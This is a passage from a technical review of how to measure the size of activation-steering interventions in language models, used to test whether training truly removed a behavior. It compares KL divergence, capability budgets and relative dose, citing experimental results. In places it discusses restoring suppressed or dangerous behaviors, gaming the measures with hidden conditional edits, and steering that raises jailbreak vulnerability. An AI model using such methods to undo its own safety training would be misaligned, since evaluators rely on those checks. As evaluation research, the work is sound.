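Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, calculate the limit instead. They steer reasoning models toward shorter intermediate steps and allow a divergence of ε = 0.001. On 50 recorded activations, they measure a, the length of the first-order change in the scores per unit of steering, and L, which describes how quickly that response changes as the activation moves. They then calculate the maximum coefficient from a, L and ε. It is 2√ε/a, or about 0.063/a,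 when L is negligible, and a larger L lowers it.

Azizi and colleagues report that this shortened the reasoning by up to 67% without loss of accuracy. They call the limit provable, but the proof needs the largest value of L along the whole step. They instead use the 95th percentile of values measured at the 50 starting points, so in practice the limit is a good estimate and not a guarantee.

Entesari and colleagues use a penalty in place of a hard limit. Their method optimizes a separate vector for every position in the response to maximize a reward, such as a score for working code, minus a multiple of ½uᵀFu. Over a whole response, steering also has an indirect effect, because it changes the words the model writes and those words change all its later predictions. The full divergence includes this indirect effect, which is hard to estimate from samples. Entesari and colleagues prove that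 the gradient of their penalty matches the gradient of the full divergence for weak steering, with an error that grows with the square of the steering vectors' length. With this penalty, their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

Zhao and colleagues and Entesari and colleagues control the divergence on the prompt the model is working on, and Azizi and colleagues set their limit from examples of the task they want to steer, so none of these methods limits off-target KL. The distinction matters for a restoring dose. Suppose a suppressed model starts its reply with a refusal 99% of the time, and we want to bring this down to 50%. If there are only two possible first words, the divergence on that token is 0.64, whatever the intervention. A limit of 0.001 on the target prompt would rule out restoring the behavior. An evaluator therefore has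 to allow the output to change on the target prompt and measure how much it changes on other prompts.

Park and colleagues instead look for off-target effects on other words after the same prompt. For example, if an experimenter steers the prompt "He is my" from male to female, the probability of "father" should ideally move to "mother", while the probability of "friend" should stay the same. Their method, dual steering, starts from a linear classifier for the concept. Among all final activations that have a required classifier score, it picks the one with the smallest D(P‖Q) from the original. They prove that this choice also changes the unrelated part of the distribution least, provided the probabilities split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else.

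In Gemma 3 4B, Park and colleagues steered from "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the classifier's direction in the ordinary way gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" at intermediate strengths, while dual steering moved probability directly from one verb form to the other. Dual steering works on the activations that feed a softmax, so it doesn't directly apply to the middle layers, where most steering happens.

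Sadeghi and Becker fixed the divergence on neutral text at a value κ and compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions ranged from one designed to separate the two classes as well as possible to the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was at least as close to the difference of means as the direction that detected the concept best. Without the fixed κ, a direction could have steered better just by disturbing the model more. But they chose κ separately for each model and concept, so their experiments don't test whether the same value means the same thing across models and concepts.

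### Objections to off-target KL

*The measured size depends on the prompts.* Neutral prompts can miss a vector's side effects. In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one with a user who has the fact wrong and one with a user who has it right. The anti-sycophancy vectors raised the score for correcting the mistaken user in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of the four, they also lowered the score when the user was right, which suggests that the vector made the model more inclined to contradict people in general. An encyclopedia sentence is unlikely to reveal this serious side effect because it has no user to contradict.

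A defender can reply that every measurement needs a reference, and that prompts are at least easy to share. Everyone could use the same published set, as they already do with benchmarks, and report κ separately for encyclopedia text, conversation and code. But experimenters who optimize their interventions could lower κ on only the published prompts. Measuring κ on some secret prompts too would reveal this.

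*Models differ in how confident they are before the intervention.* In the yes/no example, lowering the score of "yes" by 1 gives a divergence of 0.120 if "yes" started at a probability of 0.5, 0.059 if it started at 0.9, and 0.007 if it started at 0.99. The divergence is 17 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5, even though the change in score is the same. If training suppresses a behavior and also makes the model more confident on neutral text, every later intervention will have a lower κ, and the restoring dose will shrink for a reason unrelated to the behavior.

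The lower κ is accurate because the confident model's predictions did change less. The objection matters little within one model. Between models, an evaluator could compare κ with the divergence that some standard disturbance causes in each model, but the result would then depend on the choice of disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker caution that interventions with equal κ may not disrupt a particular task equally. In their data, confidence also mattered on the target questions. At one fixed κ per model, steering toward "I don't know" raised the rate of that answer by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer.

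κ also does not measure differences in meaning. Replacing "big" with "large" counts as much as replacing "true" with "false" if the probabilities are the same, which is one reason to measure benchmark losses too.

*An intervention that acts only on certain inputs looks small by this measure.* Suppose an experimenter adds a vector only when the prompt asks for French. On neutral English prompts nothing happens, so κ is exactly zero, however long the vector is. Even without an explicit condition, the later layers may respond to a direction only in certain contexts, and then κ will be small.

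In the second case, a low κ seems right, because a constant vector that restores French probably only activates an ability still stored in the weights. The explicit condition is harder to defend, because it lets an experimenter insert a large trained edit, perhaps one that supplies the behavior itself, and report a dose of zero. Measuring the divergence on the French prompts wouldn't help, because restoring the behavior greatly changes the output on those prompts. The evaluator could instead require the same intervention on every prompt, or add limits on the intervention's relative dose and number of free parameters on the prompts where it acts.

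## Size as the loss of capability on ordinary tasks

Off-target KL doesn't account for what the words mean, so some researchers measure an intervention by how much it reduces the model's performance on tasks people care about, such as answering exam questions or solving math problems. By this measure, a vector that lowers the model's exam score by 10 percentage points is a larger intervention than one that leaves the score unchanged, regardless of the vectors' lengths.

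The main advantage of this unit is that anyone can understand it. A loss of one percentage point means one more wrong answer per hundred questions, whatever the model's width or number of layers. The same calculation works for additions, removals and rotations, and people who know nothing about a model's internals can still decide how many points they would accept losing.

### Steering under a capability budget

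Raj tested how far one can steer a model under a capability budget, which capped benchmark losses at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The experiments cover four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj steered each behavior up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction per budget.

Three benchmarks set the limit: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene).

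1. *Find the right region of the model.* Raj adds the steering vector at every layer in turn, with coefficients of +1 and −1. The behavior score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior, out of two possible answers. The layer with the largest gap between the two scores becomes the center of a nine-layer window.
2. *Choose the layer.* At each layer in the window, Raj tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 and adds the best gain in one direction to the best gain in the other. The layer with the largest sum wins. Benchmark scores play no part in this choice.
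3. *Choose the strength.* At that layer, Raj measures how each coefficient changes accuracy on about 1,400 to 1,500 questions per benchmark. The strongest effect on the behavior wins, provided that the coefficient stays within the budget.
4. *Freeze and retest.* Raj then tests the chosen layer and coefficient on new behavior examples and new benchmark questions. A setting that fails is out, and nobody may adjust it.

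Staying within the budget is a stricter condition than it sounds. For each benchmark k, Raj calculates L, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A coefficient α is admissible under a budget ε if

min over k of Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

For example, if accuracy falls by 0.4 points on the worst benchmark and the interval extends to a loss of 1.3 points, the coefficient fails the 1-point budget but passes the 3-point one. A coefficient of zero is always allowed, so the procedure can end with no intervention.

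A setting passes the retest if the loss on each of the three benchmarks again stays within the budget and the confidence interval for the gain in behavior lies above zero.

| Budget | Nonzero settings chosen, out of 56 | Settings that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still had the intended effect on behavior in new examples, but only 9 passed the benchmarks again. The models' ranking also changed with the budget. Mistral 7B did best at 1 point, where 4 of its 5 settings survived, and worst at 3 points, where 8 of 14 did.

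Raj fixes the layer before looking at any benchmark, so the results may understate how far one can steer. Another layer might have produced nearly the same change in behavior with much less loss of capability.

### Why small losses are hard to measure

A benchmark score depends on which questions are in the sample. With 1,500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1500), or 1.26 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 2.5 points in each direction. A budget of 1 point of lost accuracy is smaller than the standard error.

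Raj reduces this noise by asking the model the same n questions with and without steering, so only the questions whose result changes add noise. If a fraction f of the answers change between right and wrong, equally in both directions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(f/n).

Suppose an intervention changes 3% of the results in this way and does no damage on average. On 1,500 questions, the standard error is 0.45 points, so the lower end of the interval is typically at −0.88, barely within the 1-point budget, and in some samples it falls outside. If the benchmarks are independent and have the sizes in Raj's second set of questions, this harmless intervention would pass all three only about 19% of the time. Under the 3-point budget, it would almost always pass. If it changed only 1% of the results, it would pass the 1-point budget about 88% of the time.

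Much of the jump in survival between 1 and 3 points could therefore come from the size of the tests. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. Selection lowers survival further, because settings that barely passed the first time were more likely to have had a lucky sample.

Other studies use fewer questions. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) tests steering on the first five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 285 in all. At 60% accuracy, the standard error of the score is 2.9 points. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, MMLU scores fell by only a couple of points at coefficients of +1 and −1 in the original tests of Contrastive Activation Addition. A loss of that size could easily go undetected with 285 questions.

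### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

More questions would reduce the noise, but accuracy would still miss many small changes. A multiple-choice test records only the model's top answer. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and the runner-up's rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the score stays the same.

Even when top answers change, accuracy can stay about the same, because new errors offset new correct answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this in models compressed by storing their weights at lower precision. Accuracy on seven benchmarks usually changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

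Dutta and colleagues explain why a disturbance can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils. When a model is wrong, its top two answers tend to have similar probabilities, so a small disturbance is more likely to change its choice. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the correct answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

At those rates, a model that originally answers 900 of 1,500 questions correctly loses 45 correct answers and changes 79 incorrect ones. If 40% of those 79 become correct, it gains 32. The net loss is 13 questions, or 0.9 percentage points, although 77 answers have switched between correct and incorrect.

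Perplexity has the same weakness. It depends on the average log-probability of the correct next token, so gains on some tokens can offset losses on others. Per-token KL divergences can't cancel this way because they are never negative.

One could measure small interventions by counting decision flips instead. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 802 compressed configurations, the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. KL grows with the square of a weak intervention's strength, so the flip rate should grow roughly in proportion to strength. However, the factor relating the flip rate to the square root of KL varied 1.6- to 2.6-fold for a single model, depending on the text used to measure the divergence. Steering might also follow a different rule, because a steering vector is chosen for its effect, while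 compression disturbs a model in no particular direction.

Counting flips also means that size no longer measures damage, because a corrected answer counts as much as a spoiled one. Dutta and colleagues therefore group flips with KL divergence as a measure of distance from the original model rather than of capability.

If size is measured as lost capability, some interventions have a negative size. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that weak steering sometimes raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement depended on the direction and wasn't a general benefit of small disturbances. Vu and Nguyen also report that rotated models often scored higher than unsteered ones. A unit of size should register these changes even though they improve the model.

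### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

An intervention can stay within a budget on three benchmarks and still harm other abilities. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two datasets that weren't used to choose them. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by an average of 6.63%. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget.

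The average makes the GSM8K result look more certain than it is. Only 14 of the 56 settings had a confidence interval that excluded zero. But Raj used just 64 problems, so each is worth 1.6 points and the test could easily miss a substantial loss. If steering flips 20% of the answers, which is within the 12 to 30% that Dutta and colleagues found on GSM8K for two compression settings, the interval extends about 11 points in each direction, and a typical loss of 10 points would not be significant. The other 42 settings are therefore not evidence that steering left math accuracy unchanged.

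The average is more reliable than any single setting, but all 56 settings use the same 64 problems, so an unusual selection of problems would affect every setting. Larger relative doses tended to come with larger losses on GSM8K (a rank correlation of 0.57), as we would expect if steering caused the losses.

Solving a math problem takes many steps, and steering acts on each token the model writes, so errors have more opportunity to build up than on a multiple-choice test. This could explain why scores fell more on GSM8K than on the protected benchmarks, though Raj didn't test the explanation.

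### The choice of benchmarks

The most sensitive benchmark varies by model. In Raj's experiments, the benchmark that limited steering was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag in the other three models.

The loss also depends on the type of steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares methods in Llama 3.3 70B. One method kept the MMLU score within about 3 points of the original at every strength tested. Another lowered it by 16 points when steering toward honesty, because it also classified neutral text as dishonest and kept correcting it. The same method did little damage when steering toward compassion. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering that makes a model attend to the form of an argument over its content. Scores on factual questions dropped sharply,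 while formal logic often held up better, so a budget based on logic alone would understate the size of this intervention.

Side effects also depend on which tokens are steered. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that when earlier methods were applied to every token at their best settings, the model's MMLU performance collapsed and it produced fragments of web addresses. The benchmark test therefore has to apply the intervention at the same positions as the behavior test, because otherwise it measures a different intervention.

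Standard benchmarks can miss a serious harm. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Yet the paper describes scores on MMLU and a trivia test as virtually unchanged, with typical changes of less than 5%. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) corrects steering vectors to remove this harm. The corrected and original vectors differed only slightly on four capability benchmarks, and neither consistently scored higher, so those benchmarks could hardly have shown which vector was safer.

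We can't predict which tests we need just by comparing vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect of one behavior on the other.

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities when they compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used eleven measures of side effects, covering knowledge, math, language understanding, instruction following, fluency, truthfulness, social bias, jailbreaks and needless refusals. They divided the loss on each measure by the width of its scale and averaged the results, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale.

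Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. The main finding was that no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without having a worse average side effect. For example, A-PSR, which learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token, raised the concept rating in the 9B model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average side effect of 0.12.

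An average depends on how much weight each ability gets. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and the result for prompting held in over 99% of them. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, it held in 89% of cases for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. But this tests only whether any method beats prompting on both counts. The ranking of methods by damage varied between measures, and the measure of needless refusals often agreed poorly with the others.

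Averages can also hide a severe loss. If an intervention lowers one of eleven measures by 20 points and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss is only 1.8 points. The intervention would pass a 3-point limit on the average but fail Raj's rule, which is based on the worst benchmark. The worst benchmark seems the better choice for limiting damage, because an improvement in one ability doesn't undo the loss of another. But each added benchmark gives an intervention another chance to fail by bad luck, so a longer list needs more questions per benchmark.

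### Points or proportions

Raj's budgets are absolute, so a model may lose 3 points of accuracy whether it starts at 40% or 90%. A budget could instead limit the share of its accuracy that a model may lose. The choice can change which of two models appears to lose more capability.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that finds sparse autoencoder features for a requested behavior and sets their values. They used 14 requests, such as being funny or concise, and 171 MMLU questions that the models had to reason through step by step. The table compares the steered models with the unsteered ones. (Sprejer and colleagues mainly compare steering with prompting, which gives losses of 19.9 and 13.5 points.)

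| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before steering | 64.1% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy after steering | 46.3% | 73.4% |
| Points lost | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Share of original accuracy lost | 28% | 14% |
| Share of the margin above guessing lost | 46% | 20% |
| Increase in the number of wrong answers | 50% | 83% |

The smaller model lost about one and a half times as many points of accuracy as the larger one, and twice as large a share of its original accuracy. But the larger model's wrong answers increased by a greater proportion, because it made so few to begin with. We can't tell from these figures which model is easier to damage in general, since Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, which may push the two models by different amounts.

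The margin above guessing is useful because random guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions. Under a 3-point budget, a model that starts at 30% can lose most of its 5-point margin, while one that starts at 90% can lose less than a twentieth of its margin. A model that starts at 25% has no margin to lose, so it can't meaningfully fail the test. Yang and colleagues suspect that such floor effects hide some of the damage in their 2B model.

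Accuracy can fall below the level of guessing, however, when responses without a usable answer count as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues scored responses this way, and steering Llama 3.1 8B to be "educational" lowered its accuracy to 24.7%. Part of such a loss may come from the format of the answers rather than from missing knowledge. Vu and Nguyen also found that their scores fluctuated with how the model formatted its answers.

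For models of similar ability, such as Raj's four, reporting the loss in absolute points is simple and good enough. When comparing a weak model with a strong one, an evaluator should also report the starting accuracy and the share of the margin lost.

### A limit instead of a measure

A defender of capability budgets can accept most of these objections. Accuracy is a poor measure of small interventions, but a budget only has to exclude interventions that do too much damage, and large losses are easy to detect. An evaluator could measure the restoring dose in another unit and use the budget to decide which interventions count. That would keep the evaluator from counting the behavior as restored when the model has stopped refusing only because it can produce nothing but gibberish.

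Raj uses confidence bounds to admit an intervention only if the data show that the loss is within the budget. This rule is cautious when someone plans to use the steered model, but it favors the developer when an evaluator is testing whether training removed a behavior. If the benchmark is noisy, the rule could exclude an intervention that restores the behavior and whose loss is within the budget, which would make the removal look more thorough than it was. The evaluator should use enough questions to make this unlikely, or exclude an intervention only when the data show that its loss exceeds the budget.

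The benchmarks must also not test whatever the training removed. If a developer trains a model to forget parts of biology, an intervention that brings the knowledge back could raise its score on MMLU's biology questions and offset losses in other subjects in the overall score. Scoring the subjects separately would reveal this.

The evaluator still has to choose the size of the budget, and the choice depends on what the steered model is for. A company that plans to sell it might reject a loss of 3 points, while someone trying to recover dangerous knowledge might accept a loss of 20. The evaluator can repeat the search under several budgets, as Raj did. A single budget of 3 points would miss a behavior that returns only when the model may lose 20.

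## Whether equal sizes have equal effects in other layers and models

Supporters of all five units can agree that their calculation makes sense in any model, but they disagree about whether equal sizes have equal effects, for instance whether a relative dose of 0.2 has the same effect in layer 10 as in layer 20, or in Llama as in Qwen.

"Effect" can mean the change in the target behavior or the damage to everything else. A unit of intervention size might predict one well and the other badly, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

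### Different layers

Raj tested relative dose directly by holding it at 0.20 and steering at seven depths in each of four models, between a quarter and three quarters of the way through. Raj measured how far the vector for one behavior, such as refusal, moved the probability of answers showing a different behavior, such as sycophancy. Seven behaviors make 42 ordered pairs, so there were 1,176 measurements across the seven depths and four models.

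The average absolute change was about 0.036 at 42% of the models' depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. The same dose therefore had two to six times as much effect at 42% depth as at the others. In the three models with 32 layers, the neighboring depths are only two or three layers away.

This is good evidence that relative dose doesn't predict effects across layers, but it has limits. Raj measured the influence of one behavior's vector on other behaviors, and a vector's influence on its own behavior might vary less. Raj also built a new vector at every layer, so the direction changed with depth, and the peak may partly reflect better vectors. The average combines all four models, but the Llama and Mistral models were easiest to steer at 35 to 52% of their depth and Qwen2.5 at 63 to 70%. If Qwen2.5 has a peak there, averaging it with three less responsive models would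 hide it. Raj didn't hold any other unit constant across depths, so we can't tell whether another unit would have predicted effects better.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured something close to a restoring dose. They steered Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoder features related to refusal and looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They tried the same eight coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer.

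| Model | Layer (depth) | Features that never reached the threshold | Median coefficient needed by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 (77%) | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 (85%) | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 (92%) | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 (48%) | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 (86%) | 46% | 5 |

At layer 24 of the smaller model, the output broke down over so much of the coefficient range that Khan and colleagues excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute this to the length of the residual stream, which they estimate at about 188 there and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficient applied about 2.5 times as much force. At layer 36 of the larger model, also a late layer, they think the same range was too weak for many features.

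The breakdown isn't clear evidence about relative dose, because the paper describes its coefficient in two incompatible ways. The steering formula adds the coefficient times the feature's direction. If that direction has length 1, a coefficient of 20 is a relative dose of 0.27 at layer 22 but only 0.11 at layer 24, so a longer stream can't explain the breakdown. The paper's explanation instead assumes that the coefficient is multiplied by the stream's length. A coefficient of 3 would then add a vector three times as long as the stream, which would probably leave few readable answers. The paper also uses the same symbol for the stream's length and the largest coefficient tested. Without the lengths of the added vectors, the result shows only that experimenters must choose the range of coefficients separately for each layer.

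### Different directions

Within a single layer, the scaling problem largely disappears. Whatever factor converts coefficients into lengths, it is the same for every feature, provided that the feature directions have equal lengths. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest effective coefficient ranged from 2 to 10 among the features that worked, so some features needed about five times the relative dose of others for the same effect. (The range is approximate because Khan and colleagues tried nothing between 5 and 10. Their keyword test for refusals also caught only 57.5% of them, which probably made the thresholds look too high.)

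Some of this variation is predictable. Features that pointed in a similar direction to many other features needed smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model and −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along such a feature also pushes along its neighbors, which helps if the neighbors promote refusal too. Consistent with this, the neighbors of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer. But in Qwen3 8B, the correlation disappeared among the features that reached the threshold.

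Raj's control experiments test how much direction matters when size is fixed, measuring size by vector length and by off-target KL. At 109 operating points, the learned vectors moved the target behavior by 0.124, while random vectors of equal length barely moved it. Raj tried two other controls at the same points. The first used vectors of the same length made from examples with randomly swapped labels. For the second, Raj adjusted the strength of random vectors until their off-target KL, measured on 48 prompts about the other six behaviors, was within 10% of the learned vector's.

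| Controls | Average gain of the controls | Operating points where the learned vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels, same length | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, same off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

The average gains make the controls look weaker than they are. The effects of opposite random vectors cancel, so the average can be near zero even if individual vectors change the behavior considerably. The last column is more informative because it compares the learned vector with the spread of the shuffled controls. In Llama 3.1, the learned vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile at only 53% of the operating points. Shuffled vectors can still point partly in the same direction as the learned vector, as they did in SteerCheck.

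Two vectors of equal length, or of equal off-target KL, can thus have very different effects on a behavior. This isn't a flaw in a measure of side effects, but neither unit can predict the effect on a behavior unless we also know the vector's direction. The cosine between two behaviors' vectors isn't enough either. In the fixed-dose experiment, its rank correlation with the effect of one behavior's vector on the other behavior was only 0.29, and it fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs of both the cosine and the effect.

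Direction also affects how much an intervention disturbs the output overall. Guda altered the part of the residual stream that remains after removing the direction of the predicted token and the directions along which prompts differ most. This part has thousands of dimensions. Scrambling its direction without changing its length produced an average KL divergence of 2.846 nats across ten models. Halving its length without changing its direction produced 0.047 nats, about a sixtieth as much. Scrambling was also more disruptive in all ten models when they generated text, leaving 6.1% of the outputs unchanged, compared with 38.8% for halving.

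The factor of 60 exaggerates the importance of direction because the two changes differ in length. Scrambling leaves the component roughly perpendicular to its original direction, so the change is about √2, or 1.41, times the component's length, compared with 0.5 times for halving. If KL grew with the square of length, the difference in length would account for a factor of 8 and leave about 7.5 for direction, but the square rule is unreliable for changes this large. The Pythia-410M experiment, which matched lengths, also found a gap, though it narrowed as the changes grew.

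In Guda's measurements, rank alone was an especially poor predictor of how much an edit disturbed the output. Randomly rotating a part of the stream with about four dimensions gave a divergence of 0.052, almost the same as halving the component with thousands of dimensions. Scrambling that larger component gave a divergence 60 times as large as halving it.

### Different models

Relative dose is best supported as a measure of how much an intervention increases prediction error. The two were closely correlated across Raj's settings (a rank correlation of 0.819), but a given dose doesn't necessarily increase error by the same amount in every model.

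The linear correlation between dose and damage was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each of the four models, but only 0.63 when Raj pooled them. We would expect such a drop if the same dose did more damage in some models than in others. Suppose doses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 raise the error by 1, 2 and 3 units in one model and by 4, 8 and 12 in another. The correlation is perfect within each model but only 0.53 across both.

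The rank correlations don't show the same drop, as the pooled value is higher than those for three of the four individual models. The pattern also doesn't recur for losses on math problems, where the pooled linear correlation was 0.71 and the individual ones ranged from 0.35 to 0.82. With 14 settings per model and 64 math problems, these figures are noisy. A cautious reading is that relative dose can roughly rank interventions by damage across similar models, but can't predict how much damage a given dose will do in a new one.

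Guda's scrambling experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. It applied the same operation about 12.5% of the way through each of ten models, so relative to the component's length, the change was about the same size in each. But the divergence ranged from 1.0 to 7.2 nats. Scrambling is much cruder than steering, so the spread may differ for steering vectors.

One possible reason for the spread is that later layers undo some changes, and some models do this better than others. Guda turned the directions along which prompts differ most by about 102 degrees at an early layer. By the second-to-last layer, these directions were back within 2 degrees of their original orientation in the seven models that use all their weights for every token. In GPT-OSS 120B, which uses only some of its weights for each token, they were still 4.7 degrees off, and about 30 degrees off on more varied prompts.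 The size of a change at the layer where the experimenter makes it can therefore be a poor predictor of its size at the output.

Some evidence supports using natural variation to measure size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes steering two models that were instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. One of its methods adds a fixed number of class differences. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion. The table shows the best settings that kept the text coherent.

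| Behavior | Model | Class differences added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 24 | 75 |
| Honesty | Qwen3.6 27B | 5 | 31 | 80 |
| Compassion | Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 25 | 78 |
| Compassion | Qwen3.6 27B | 3 | 20 | 71 |

The gains were all between 49 and 53 points, and for each behavior the two models needed similar numbers of class differences. Honesty needed more than compassion in both models, so the unit transferred fairly well between models but not between behaviors. This evidence is limited because the experimenters tried only whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the best value for Qwen's honesty may be above 5. They also picked the best layer for each model separately and looked for the best score rather than the number of class differences that produces a fixed gain.

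The same experiments show why a comparison between models must also match the steered positions. When the experimenters steered only the response, not the prompt, the honesty gains fell from 51 to 14 points in Llama and from 49 to 14 in Qwen, even though the layer, the vector and the number of class differences were the same.

### When a higher setting doesn't make a larger change

All these comparisons assume that the experimenter knows how large the change was, but with some methods the experimenter can't tell this from the setting. Two other methods in the same paper change activations only at tokens that a classifier places on the wrong side of a boundary, such as one between honest and dishonest activations. One method moves these activations to a chosen target beyond the boundary, and the other reflects them across it by a distance proportional to the coefficient.

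The experimenters increased the coefficient and measured the length of the change, the shift along the steering direction, the length of the response and how improbable the text was under the unsteered model. With a fixed added vector, both the length of the change and the shift grew. With the two selective methods, the length of the change hardly grew.

Raising the reflection coefficient from 1 to 4 makes the displacement of any given activation four times as long, yet the average change stays about the same. Presumably, stronger steering leaves fewer activations on the wrong side of the boundary, or leaves them closer to it, but the experimenters didn't test this. In any case, as with clamping, one has to measure the displacement itself.

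An intervention's size also has to be measured on the same prompts as its effect. On the honesty test in Llama 3.3 70B, the method with a chosen target shifted activations about a third as far along the steering direction as the fixed vector did. But it lost 16 points on MMLU because it also steered neutral text, while the fixed vector lost about 13. Measuring its size on the honesty prompts could not have shown how much it changed activations on the MMLU questions.

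### The same intervention in five units

The units can give conflicting results. For example, suppose training has stopped models A and B from writing French. An experimenter builds a French vector for each model using the same method, adds it at 40% of the model's depth, and raises the strength until half of the replies are in French.

The vector needed has length 12 in model A and 15 in model B. The residual stream has length 60 in model A and 150 in model B, and the standard deviation of activations along the French direction is 6 in model A and 3 in model B. On neutral prompts, the output's average sensitivity to a small step in that direction, vᵀFv in the KL formula, is 0.002 in model A and 0.0004 in model B.

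| Unit | Model A | Model B | Larger intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative dose | 12/60 = 0.20 | 15/150 = 0.10 | A |
| Standard deviations | 12/6 = 2 | 15/3 = 5 | B |
| Rank | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| Off-target KL | ½ × 12² × 0.002 = 0.144 | ½ × 15² × 0.0004 = 0.045 | A |
| Benchmark points lost | 1 | 3 | B |

These calculations are all correct. A vector of length 15 is small relative to model B's residual stream activations, which are long, but those activations rarely move that far along the French direction. The vector hardly changes model B's predictions on the neutral prompts, yet it makes model B answer more exam questions incorrectly. This can happen because exam questions are a different kind of text.

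Both interventions had the same effect on French by design. If equal sizes meant equal effects in some unit, the two models would have the same value in that unit. Only rank is the same in both models, but it is 1 for any added vector, including one too weak to bring back any French.

### A test on a model left out

To find out which unit carries over best across layers and models, researchers would need to apply many interventions to several model families, record the size of each intervention in every unit, and check which unit best predicts the results in a model they left out. No study discussed here has done this.

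1. *Choose the models.* Take several models from each of at least three or four families. Each left-out model provides only one test of whether a unit carries over, so a thousand more interventions on the same four models would add little.
2. *Vary the interventions.* Use learned vectors for several behaviors, random vectors, removals, rotations and edits of several directions. Apply them at many layers, with strengths from no visible effect to gibberish.
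3. *Record every unit.* Use the same neutral prompts, reference text and token positions for all models, and measure the displacement instead of relying on the coefficient.
4. *Measure the results on separate data.* If the same exam questions supplied both the size in lost points and the damage to be predicted, lost capability would win automatically. Off-target KL needs separate prompts for the same reason.
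5. *Predict the left-out model.* For each unit, fit a curve that relates size to effect in the other models, use it to predict the left-out model's results, and repeat with a different model left out. Then leave out a whole family at a time, which is harder.

An intervention's effect depends so much on its direction that a single curve for all interventions would predict behavior badly in any unit. The researchers should therefore fit a separate curve for each behavior and type of intervention. For instance, they would test whether French vectors at a dose of 0.2 have the same effect in a new model as they did in the others. They should also make predictions from the raw coefficient, and from the average effect with no information about size, because a unit is useful only if it predicts better than both.

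The fits should allow for curves that level off or turn down, since a straight-line fit would count the breakdown at high strengths as error in the unit. One correction factor per model, estimated from a few trial interventions, would also be worth including. If the factor removes most of the error, evaluators could still use the unit after calibrating it on each new model.

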